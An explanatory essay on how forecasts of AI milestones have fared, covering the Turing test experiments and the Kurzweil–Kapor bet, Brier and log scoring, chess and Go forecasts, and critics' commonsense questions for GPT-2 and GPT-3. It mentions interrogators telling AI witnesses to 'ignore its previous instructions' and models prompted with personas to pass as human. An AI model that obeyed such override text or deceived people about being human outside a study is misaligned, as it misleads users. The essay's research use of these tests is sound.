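# How predictions about AI milestones have fared: critics, proponents and the scoring of their forecasts

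## What makes a prediction about AI checkable

People have made public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since the early years of the electronic computer. Most concern milestones, which are specific things a machine either can or cannot do, such as winning a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. Proponents predict that AI will reach a given milestone by a given time, and critics predict that it won't. The same person can be a proponent about chess and a critic about driverless cars. Many of the predictions are now old enough to compare with events, and both sides often do so, usually to show that the other has a bad record. A fair comparison is difficult because many predictions leave out information needed to check them.

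The Turing test is the best-known AI milestone, but people use the name for more than one test. Rao (2026) reported in *AI has passed the Turing test*, an article in the magazine The Week, that two AI models had convinced people they were human. Whether that result settles a prediction depends on which test the forecaster had in mind.

### One name, several tests

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In his "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and has to work out which is which. The players are at first a man and a woman, and then a machine takes the man's place. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that he believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) could be programmed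 to play the game well. An average interrogator would then have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions, so the machine would have to fool people at least three times in ten.

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000, payable to a charity, on a much longer version of the Turing test (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kapor bet that no computer will have passed by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one will. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). In each trial, three judges interview four candidates by text, one computer and three humans, and each judge spends two hours with each candidate. The computer must meet two conditions. At least two judges must take it for a human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and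 the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans. A session has at least three such trials, and the rules leave open how their results combine.

The best evidence for the 2026 headline comes from a test much closer to Turing's. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time, then decide which was the human. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific, and analysed 1,023 games. Most of the AI systems were large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. They also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

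One set of instructions told the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With these instructions, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, meaning that interrogators picked it over the real human, and LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56%. With a much shorter instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus some background information, the same two models won 36% and 38%. ELIZA won 23%, about as often as GPT-4o with the short instruction. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an additional experiment of 396 fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

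Jones and Bergen count a pass when interrogators do no better than chance at finding the human, whereas Turing's prediction required only that they mistake the machine for the human 30% of the time. By Turing's standard, both models pass overall even with the short instruction, although not against the undergraduates, who picked them less than 28% of the time. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 27% of its games against the Prolific participants. It came within three points of the standard Turing expected machines to reach around 2000, which is some reason to doubt that meeting that standard shows very much. Jones and Bergen write that no earlier system had passed the test, which would make Turing's date about 25 years too early. Using his lower standard makes the date only slightly more accurate, since interrogators in earlier three-party tests detected older language models more than 90%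 of the time.

### Where the bet stands

As far as the public record shows, Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor is still open, and it can stay open until the end of 2029. The bet's listing names no winner. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a play-money prediction market, pays out only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner, and its terms exclude every Turing test except the Foundation's own. In 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google* reported that Kurzweil still gave 2029 as the date for the Turing test and said it might prove conservative.

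The experiments favour Kurzweil in one respect, since tripling the length of the conversation did not let interrogators catch the models. But the bet's two hours is eight times as long as those longer conversations, and Kapor had in mind "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine. The interrogators in the experiments mostly weren't like that. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few people tried either. A judge in the bet will presumably know to try both. Kurzweil has also been cautious about declaring a win. When people announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, he found it lacking and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and he expected a long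 period of dubious claims.

Forecasters disagree widely about the bet. In October 2025, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance on a question posed by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Manifold's traders gave him 60% that July, and two other versions of the question, listed beside the market *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, stood at 52% and 55%. Some of this gap may reflect disagreement about the rules more than about what the machines can do. A commenter on a third market, *AGI When?*, argued that nobody will train a model to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. The persona experiments weaken that argument, because existing models needed only a page of instructions to pose as people for fifteen minutes. But they don't refute it, because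 keeping up an invented life story under two hours of hostile questioning is harder, and Kurzweil himself named this in 2002 as a handicap for the machine.

### The parts of a checkable prediction

A stranger can check a prediction about AI if the forecaster writes down in advance the system, the task, the standard of success, the help and money allowed, the deadline, the judge and a probability. The written rules for deciding whether the prediction came true are called its resolution criteria.

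Naming the system matters because a prediction about "a computer" is very different from one about "GPT-4.5". Kapor's side of the bet covers every computer anyone builds before the deadline, so one success defeats it, and Kurzweil can still win after many failures. The task sets how long the conversation lasts, and the standard sets how often the machine has to win. The ELIZA result shows how much the outcome depends on the standard. The outcome also depends on who the interrogators are. LLaMa with the persona instructions won 65% of its games against Prolific participants and 45% against undergraduates, who shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about it.

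Of everything on the list, forecasters most often forget to specify what help the system may have. The persona instructions doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, and Jones and Bergen had picked them after trying five prompts on seven models. They argue that this isn't cheating, since every program runs on instructions that somebody wrote, and that seems right. Still, a prediction that GPT-4.5 would fail a five-minute test, made without mentioning prompts, would have been neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. A prediction that a system "can do" a task is similarly unclear if the system succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, or only at a price nobody would pay.

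Deadlines are often ambiguous. Turing's "about fifty years" could mean 1995 or 2005. Many people would read "By 2029" in the bet's proposition as "before 2029 begins", but under the rules Kurzweil wins if a computer passes at any time before the end of that year. A committee with one member for each side and a third whose position is between the two writes the detailed procedures and judges whatever the rules don't settle. Turing named nobody to settle his forecast, so people still argue about it.

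Finally, a prediction is easier to check if it gives a probability. Turing wrote "I believe", and Kapor, asking himself whether a pass was likely enough to believe in, answered "In my opinion, no". Neither gave a number, so either statement could express 55 per cent confidence or 99 per cent. A stake of money shows which side a person backs, but not how sure they are.

### When it happens, and what it shows

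People can argue for years about a milestone without noticing that some of them disagree about when, or whether, a machine will reach it, and others about what reaching it would show. Kapor and Kurzweil both treat the Turing test as a serious obstacle, and they disagree mainly about when, or whether, a machine will pass it. Kurzweil holds that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without full human-level intelligence. Kapor holds that a machine with no body, feelings or human experience can't fool a careful judge.

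Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor whom Turing quotes, had the second kind of disagreement. He would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". No transcript could prove him wrong, because he made no prediction about what a transcript would contain. Turing called the argument a denial that the test is valid. Today this would be called a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability that people take it to measure.

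The recent experiments give the doubters some support on that question. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game tests how humanlike a witness seems, and that intelligence is only one part of that. Interrogators explained their choices mostly by the witness's writing style and the flow of the conversation, and some judged ELIZA human because it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises an article in Science in which Jose Hernandez-Orallo and six co-authors want evaluators to stop asking whether a system can imitate or replace a human, and to ask instead whether it suits a particular role, whether it strengthens the people who work with it, and how it affects society.

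A critic may be wrong about when a machine will reach a milestone but right about what it would mean, or the reverse. If a machine passes a chat test in 2027, that doesn't contradict someone who said in 2002 that passing would prove little. Someone who said that no machine would pass was wrong, and arguing afterwards that the test proves little doesn't change that. (People tend to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, which is known as the AI effect.) Proponents can make a similar mistake by treating a correct date as proof of everything they said the milestone would mean.

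There is also a gap between capability, meaning what a system can do in a test, and deployment, meaning what people regularly use it for. Turing's forecast that it would be *possible* to program such a machine was about capability. On the same page, he also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, which no laboratory result can test. Jones and Bergen argue that models like those they tested could replace people, undetected, in jobs built on brief conversations. Their experiments support the claim that this is possible, but how many employers have done it and whether customers accept it require separate evidence. A forecaster can be right about when a system will pass the test and still be wrong by many years about when it will replace workers.

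### Scoring a probability

Once a prediction has a probability and a clear outcome, scoring it takes one line of arithmetic. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

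| | Forecaster who said 10% | Forecaster who said 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |
| Log score if it happens | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 | −ln 0.4 = 0.92 |
| Log score if it doesn't | −ln 0.9 = 0.11 | −ln 0.6 = 0.51 |

Both scores reward people for stating what they really think. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. The expected log score is also lowest at p = q. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. A Brier score can't exceed 1, but a log score has no upper limit. Someone who gives 1% to an event that then happens scores 4.61, and someone who gives it zero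 scores infinity. Turing collected objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". Read literally, "never" is a probability of zero, so one success would make that critic's log score permanently infinite. The same would happen to a proponent who called something certain if it then failed to happen.

If the milestone arrives, anyone who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should now favour the second by four to one, because the second gave it four times the probability that the first did. If it doesn't arrive, they should favour the first by only three to two. Neither result is close to conclusive. Even if the first forecaster's 10% was exactly right, that forecaster would still lose this comparison one time in ten.

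More questions make it easier to tell which forecaster is better. If the two gave the same 10% and 40% on ten independent questions, and one of the ten events happened, the odds in favour of the first forecaster would be 1.5⁹ ÷ 4, or nearly ten to one. With two events out of twenty, they would be about 92 to one. These odds assume that the questions are independent, but one advance in language models can bring a dozen milestones forward together, so twenty predictions about chatbots may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

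With a longer list of predictions, one can also check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Calibration is useful, but it is easy to achieve without knowing which events will happen. If three of ten milestones are reached, someone who gave each a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Someone who gave 80% to those three and 10% to the other seven would score better, at about 0.02.

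Scores also need a baseline for comparison. This is usually the no-change forecast, which assumes that things will stay as they are and so predicts that a milestone nobody has reached will remain unreached. On the list of ten, it gives every milestone a probability of zero and gets an average Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the score of the person who said 30% throughout. On a list of remote milestones with a one-year deadline, it would be very hard to beat, and a critic who predicts that none of them will happen deserves little credit for agreeing with it. A proponent who predicts that next year's models will outscore this year's deserves about as little. If Jones and Bergen are right that no machine passed the Turing test before their own experiments, a person who had said "no machine will pass this year" every January since 1951 would have been correct more than seventy times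 in a row, but would have given no warning of the year when a machine finally passed.

The bet's outcome will add one more data point. At the figures above, if Kurzweil wins, Metaculus's forecasters will get a Brier score of 0.02 and Manifold's traders will get 0.16. If Kapor wins, the scores will be 0.72 and 0.36. A Kurzweil win should shift trust towards Metaculus, multiplying the odds in its favour by about 1.4, and a Kapor win should shift trust towards Manifold by a factor of about 2.7.

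## Chess and Go, 1957 to 2016

The early public forecasts about chess programs missed by decades, and some of the forecasters were soon arguing about what they had predicted. Chess ought to be easier to forecast than the Turing test, because everyone accepts the rules, a finished game has an undisputed result, and tournament players have numerical ratings.

### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a speech at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with his collaborator Allen Newell, and it appeared in print the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon told the audience that machines able to think, learn and create already existed. He then made four predictions, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reprinted in full in *Alchemy and Artificial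 Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). Within ten years:

1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

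By November 1967 the chess prediction had failed. The best evidence of how well machines could play chess was a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and even its admirers claimed only that it played respectably in tournaments.

The theorem prediction had failed too. Programs had proved theorems, but mathematicians already knew them. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had written one that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic, and a later program by Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes. The nearest thing to a discovery was a short proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. If AB equals AC, the triangle ABC matches its own mirror image ACB, so angle B equals angle C. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby credited this proof to a geometry program and thought it new. Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, around 300 AD. In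 *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert added that the program had never existed. He wrote that people had reached the proof in 1956 by working through Marvin Minsky's rules for proving theorems by hand, and that the story was embellished as it spread.

The last two predictions are harder to settle. Composers had used computers to write music by 1967, but Simon didn't specify which critics had to approve of it, or how many. The psychology prediction failed on any ordinary count, since most psychological theories were not programs, but "qualitative statements" is loose enough that a defender could dispute this. Simon attached no probability to any of the four predictions.

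### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

Dreyfus wrote his paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, two years before Simon's deadline. He argued that AI research repeatedly ran into unexpected difficulty after early success. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and nobody had improved it since.

Dreyfus blamed the difficulty of computer chess on exponential growth in the number of possible move sequences. Papert accepted about 30 legal moves as a plausible average for a chess position and 7 for checkers. At those averages, looking six turns ahead, three for each player, means examining 30⁶ or about 729 million sequences in chess, but only 7⁶ or about 118,000 in checkers. A chess program can reduce this number with heuristics, rules of thumb for picking out the moves worth examining. Dreyfus objected that every known heuristic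 either excluded some good moves or left too many to examine. He thought human players escape the problem because they first use a vague awareness of the whole position to "zero in" on a promising part of the board, and only then count out particular moves. He concluded that digital computers could handle games like chess only to a small extent, and that significant progress would need a completely different kind of computer.

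Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, Richard Greenblatt's chess program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* dates the game to 1967. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game, and its only comment was a line from Dreyfus's own paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus complained that this misquoted him, because he had been stating a fact about the present, not making a prediction. Papert replied that on this reading Dreyfus could never be wrong, because if a digital computer behaved intelligently tomorrow, Dreyfus could say that his claim that computers cannot do so had been true when he wrote it.

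Dreyfus was right about the sentence, which comes from a survey of the field as it stood in 1965. It begins with the word "Still", which Papert's quotation leaves out, and goes on to remark that the world championship was only two years away. But the paper does contain a prediction, that significant progress had to wait for another kind of computer, and his opponents should have quoted that instead. The prediction is hard to score because it has no deadline and doesn't specify how well a program must play to count as significant. Papert used this vagueness against Dreyfus. He argued that if Mac Hack was not significant, Dreyfus should not have called researchers deluded, because ordinary competent play was already a worthwhile goal. If it was significant, Dreyfus's method had failed on the example he discussed at greatest length.

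Papert was not always fair himself. He wrote that Dreyfus discussed chess programs as if nothing had happened since the ten-year-old's victory, although Dreyfus mentions a more recent attempt at MIT and calls its play stupid. Papert has the better case on another point. Dreyfus had accused Simon of publishing an article in 1962 that made the chess prediction look almost fulfilled, but the article was about human subjects following a set of rules to find winning combinations. Four months later, a paper from Simon's own group, which Dreyfus quotes, described the existing chess programs as mediocre.

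### Levy's bet

Unlike Dreyfus, David Levy gave a date for his prediction. In August 1968 he was the Scottish chess champion and a programming assistant at Glasgow University. He beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a leading figure in AI, in a friendly game at a party during an AI workshop in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) gives the stake's value at the time as $1,250. Levy then earned £895 a year. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, immediately took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

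Levy described what followed in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). About a year later Papert joined for £250. He had wanted to bet on five years, but Levy told Papert that would be unfair to him. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had co-written a chess program, also joined for £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his stake to £500 and made a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop. That brought the total to £1,250, and nobody wrote the terms down.

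By 1978 the strongest challenger was CHESS 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin that ran on a powerful computer in Minneapolis. Levy played it in Toronto at the end of August, in a match of up to six games. He had noticed that programs could look only a few moves ahead, so he made quiet moves whose purpose would appear much later. He nearly lost the first game this way but drew it, then won the next two. In the fourth he experimented with a sharp, unsound opening and lost. He returned to his quiet style in the fifth game and won it, taking the match by 3½ to 1½.

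Levy's one loss to CHESS 4.7 shows why people should write down the terms of a bet. McCarthy had predicted a program that "can beat" Levy, and this one did, once. Levy rated it at least 200 points below himself. Under the standard rating formula, a player 200 points weaker should still score about 24% of the points, so an occasional win was to be expected. McCarthy, Michie and Papert evidently thought the match decided the bet, because they all paid, but Kozdrowicki did not.

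McCarthy wrote in a letter sent with his cheque that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy and the progress had instead come from "brute force" programs that examined enormous numbers of positions without much understanding. This was an odd consolation, since the bet allowed any kind of program and brute force had made it easier for McCarthy to win. But unlike many losing forecasters, he paid up and didn't claim that the result should have been different.

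In 1973 Levy wrote that he would still win his bet if it were extended by ten years, to 1988. In 1979 he bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no program would beat him in the next five years, and won in 1984 by easily beating Cray Blitz, the reigning computer champion. He then stopped betting because he saw that programs were making serious progress, and put up $1,000 towards a $5,000 prize for the first team to beat him in a match. At the end of 1989 he played Deep Thought, a program first developed at Carnegie Mellon University, and lost 4–0, as he had predicted.

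Levy was right about 1978, and McCarthy was right that such a program was coming, but it took 21 years instead of ten. Papert, who had mocked Dreyfus for pessimism the year before he placed the bet, was wrong by some fifteen years. His five years would have run out in about 1974. Levy did better than the others because he changed his forecasts as the programs improved. His reason in 1973, that there had been little conceptual progress in more than twenty years, was a less reliable guide than his results, since programs could improve a great deal without new concepts. Experts were still divided in 1984, when a panel at a computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

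Dreyfus deserves credit for one forecast that his opponents ignored. He wrote in 1965 that a chess player who could hand over the counting to a machine would be a formidable opponent. In the first trial, in the late 1970s, Slate and his program teamed up against Levy, who won easily. But about twenty years later Garry Kasparov, the world champion, promoted games between teams of a human and a program, and by 2005 Levy thought a top grandmaster with a program was much stronger than either alone.

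### Hofstadter's condition

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that a program would need talents beyond chess to beat everyone, whereas Levy had never suggested that one would need them to beat him. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered "No". He explained that programs might beat anyone, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", and might well turn down a game because they were bored with chess and preferred to discuss poetry. He called this a speculation and warned that his opinions might change.

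Hofstadter claimed that if a program could beat anyone at chess, it would have general intelligence. His "No" did not rule out such a program. Continued losses by programs would not count against his claim, but a program that beat everyone and could do nothing else would refute it. Kasparov relied on much the same condition in 1989 but drew a bolder conclusion. He said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books and write the best plays, and that this was impossible.

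Kasparov played Deep Blue, which IBM built with some of the people who had worked on Deep Thought. Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* records that he lost the first game in February 1996 but won the match 4–2. He lost a six-game rematch in May 1997.

Deep Blue chose its moves by search. A chess machine of this kind generates every move it could make, then every reply, and so on to some depth. It scores each final position and works backwards to find the first move that leads to the best result against the best replies. Each extra turn multiplies the number of positions by about 38, according to *Gary K.Kasparov*, an online explanation of how such machines work. Alpha-beta pruning reduces that factor to about six by dropping a move once the program finds a reply that makes it worse than one already examined. The Washington Examiner put Deep Blue's speed at 200 million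 operations a second. If each operation covers one position, that comes to 36 billion positions in three minutes, a typical time for a move. This is enough to look between six and seven turns ahead without pruning, and more than thirteen with it.

Alpha-beta pruning and faster hardware roughly explain how chess programs got around Dreyfus's objection. The pruning skips only moves that cannot affect the program's choice, so it doesn't throw away good moves as he feared. The search still grows exponentially, but the smaller multiplier and faster hardware made it manageable. Papert had asked in 1968 whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, and complained that Dreyfus never considered the question. But the Deep Blue team thought the main improvement between the two matches was in how the machine evaluated positions, rather than in its speed.

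Deep Blue had nothing resembling general intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?", let alone talk about poetry. The 1997 match therefore refuted both Hofstadter's conditional claim and Kasparov's unconditional prediction that no machine would beat the champion.

### What they said about chess afterwards

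As early as February 1996, when Kasparov had just won the first match, Hofstadter told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* that chess could be played without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. He now thought music and literature were the arts that needed a soul. This was long before he changed his mind about AI in 2023.

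He admitted that he had been wrong, so he was not moving the goalposts. Once a program played superb chess and could do nothing else, he could not honestly keep claiming that such play required broader abilities. Perhaps he should also have become less sure that music and literature required a soul, because that belief rested on the same kind of intuition that had just misled him about chess.

Davis judged Hofstadter's 1979 speculation less harshly than Hofstadter did. Writing between the two matches, he called it thoroughly disproved but "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. He added that his point would hold even if Kasparov lost, since a reasoner who can abstract has far greater creative powers than one who can't. Kasparov lost the following year, which removed Davis's evidence. Davis's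 point may well be true, but once he had said it would survive a defeat, no chess result could count against it.

Simon, whose prediction was off by thirty years, explained that he had expected programs to succeed through selectivity, by knowing where to look as a grandmaster does, and had not understood how much brute force would contribute. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because it combined search with a sophisticated way of discarding useless lines. The philosopher John Searle answered "Baloney". He said chess is mathematically trivial, since every position has an optimal move, and a machine that plays it better than people is no more important than a pocket calculator. The mathematical point was not new in 1996, as Dreyfus had granted in 1965 that one could in principle calculate the whole of chess. But Deep Blue came nowhere near doing so, and the existence of an optimal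 move did not help in finding it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended Simon's view in Boing Boing (2007), arguing that Kasparov's brain is also, as far as anyone knows, a massively parallel search engine with very good ways of ignoring unlikely moves. This is hard to rule out, but it uses "search" to describe very different processes. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving, while Deep Blue considered billions. Deep Blue didn't reproduce whatever else a grandmaster's brain does to choose a move.

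The AI researcher Drew McDermott erred in the opposite direction from Simon. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admitted that after the 1996 match he had told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans, when in fact it took fifteen months.

### Go

In the 1996 newspaper report, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "new arbitrary measure" would replace chess, and suggested Go. Dreyfus had put chess and Go in the same category in 1965, as games that need both intuition about the whole board and detailed counting.

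Brute-force search works far less well in Go than in chess. Players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 38 in chess. At Deep Blue's speed, a program without pruning could look only four or five turns ahead in three minutes. Looking seven turns ahead in Go means examining (250 ÷ 38)⁷, or roughly half a million, times as many positions as in chess, which would take about nineteen doublings of computer speed to make up. A forecaster in 1997 who assumed that speed doubles every two years would have expected Go programs to reach Deep Blue's depth in about 2035. Even that might have seemed optimistic, because counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but counting stones is of little use for most of a game of Go.

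In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. It still used search, but it relied on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. They had learned from human games and from games that AlphaGo played against itself. Good suggestions let the program ignore most of the 250 moves, so the calculation from hardware speed was off by about two decades.

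AlphaGo partly vindicated Dreyfus, and in a more interesting way than anything in chess had. He had said that good play in such games depends on a sense of where to look, and that nobody had managed to write this down as rules. AlphaGo's designers didn't write such rules either, but let the program learn where to look. However, the program ran on digital computers, which he had said could not get very far in such games.

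## Simple questions and pictures that AI models got wrong, 2020 to 2025

Language models learn to write from examples, much as AlphaGo's neural networks learned which Go moves to consider, and by 2020 the best of them wrote fluent English. Critics responded with questions that a child could answer but the models got wrong, and argued that larger models would keep making the same kinds of mistake.

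### Why a childish mistake might matter

Suppose someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another. A person keeps a mental record of the scene and can use it to work out how many trophies there are, where they are, and what will happen if the table tips over. Researchers call a record like this a world model. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which it can often do without such a record. For example, it can complete "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek" because "Athens" and "Greek" often appear near each other.

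A critic can try to tell these two ways of answering apart by asking a question that is trivial for anyone keeping track, but that probably nobody has written down before. If the answer is absurd, the model probably wasn't keeping track. More text and computing power would then help only by making more questions familiar, and there would always be unfamiliar ones left. So the critic predicts that each new model will fix some old errors, but that equally simple new ones will be just as easy to find.

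The rival prediction comes from the scaling hypothesis, which holds that models of this kind keep improving as they get larger and learn from more data. If so, simple errors should become rarer with each model, until nobody can find one that a child would avoid. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, said that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020). He argued that prediction is only one component of comprehension, since people easily understand sentences they didn't predict. That is true of people, but it doesn't refute Sutskever's claim, because a system that always predicted the right number of trophies, in every possible story about trophies, would have to be counting them somehow. It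 was unclear whether training on text would ever produce such a system.

Some critics thought that no amount of text could teach a model how the physical world works. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to pose as one of them, until the other asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. The octopus has never connected the words with bears or sticks, so it can't help. In 2022 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He thought that no text explains this, so no model trained only on text would ever learn it. Chatbots were answering that question correctly within about a year. The octopus argument is harder to refute because it is mainly about what the words mean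 to the machine. But insofar as it was a prediction that such a system couldn't give useful advice about bears, it has failed too.

### The Winograd schemas

An earlier test was meant to rule out word association. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed it in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) as an alternative to the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. On a web page also titled *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz give Terry Winograd's famous example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. A program that always links "they" to the same noun will get one of the two sentences right and score 50%.

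By 2019, language models with extra training on Winograd schemas were getting more than 90% right. In 2022 Davis and Morgenstern, two of the people who had set the test, published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Marcus and others. They were publicly conceding that machines had passed the test, which critics rarely do. Marcus and Davis still think that language models lack common sense. That view is consistent with their concession only if they accept that the schemas turned out to be a poor measure of common sense.

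### Marcus's questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus's essay of January 2020 tested GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 gave the right languages for Athens, Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai, but for only one of five smaller places. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. He belongs to a tradition which holds that people are born with some mechanisms for tracking objects, places and causes, and GPT-2 had no such mechanisms built in.

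OpenAI released the much larger GPT-3 that summer. It would not give Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, reported the same weaknesses as before. They wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit", and that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". The hundredfold figure is a mistake. By the figures Marcus gives in the two articles, the text grew about elevenfold, from 40 to 450 gigabytes, while the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion.

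People with access to GPT-3 had already tried Marcus's GPT-2 questions on it and reported good answers. One of them, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, wrote in *GPT-3* that the model was different in kind from GPT-2 because it could pick up many tasks from an example or an instruction. Two years later Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put both sets of questions to a newer version of GPT-3. The table gives some of his results, from *My Bet* (2022).

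| Situation in the prompt | Model that Marcus tested | Its continuation | Newer GPT-3, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another | GPT-2 | five trophies | three |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | GPT-2 | 24 cookies | 4 |
| You leave your keys in a pub and go home | GPT-2 | the keys are on an "old genie" in England | the keys are in my purse |
| You drink cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it | GPT-3 | "You are now dead." | you take a sip to check the taste |
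| The dining table is wider than the doorway | GPT-3 | saw the door in half | take the legs off the table |
| Your clothes are still at the dry cleaner's | GPT-3 | "I have a lot of clothes." | at the dry cleaner's |
| Jack already has a top, so don't buy him one | GPT-3 | "He will get a top." | "He will like a bottom." |

Alexander scored the newer model at five to seven out of nine on the questions GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half out of six on those GPT-3 had failed. He argued that Marcus was repeating a cycle in which he showed a model failing a trivial task, a later model did the task, and Marcus found a slightly less trivial one. But Alexander conceded that this doesn't prove Marcus wrong, because somebody could correct ELIZA's blunders one at a time for years without giving it anything like human intelligence.

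The original questions are weak evidence for either side because of how the critics chose them. Marcus and Davis published all 157 of their tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, counting 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed tests. They call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had first tried their ideas on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, discarded the ones it handled well, and kept no record of how many they discarded.

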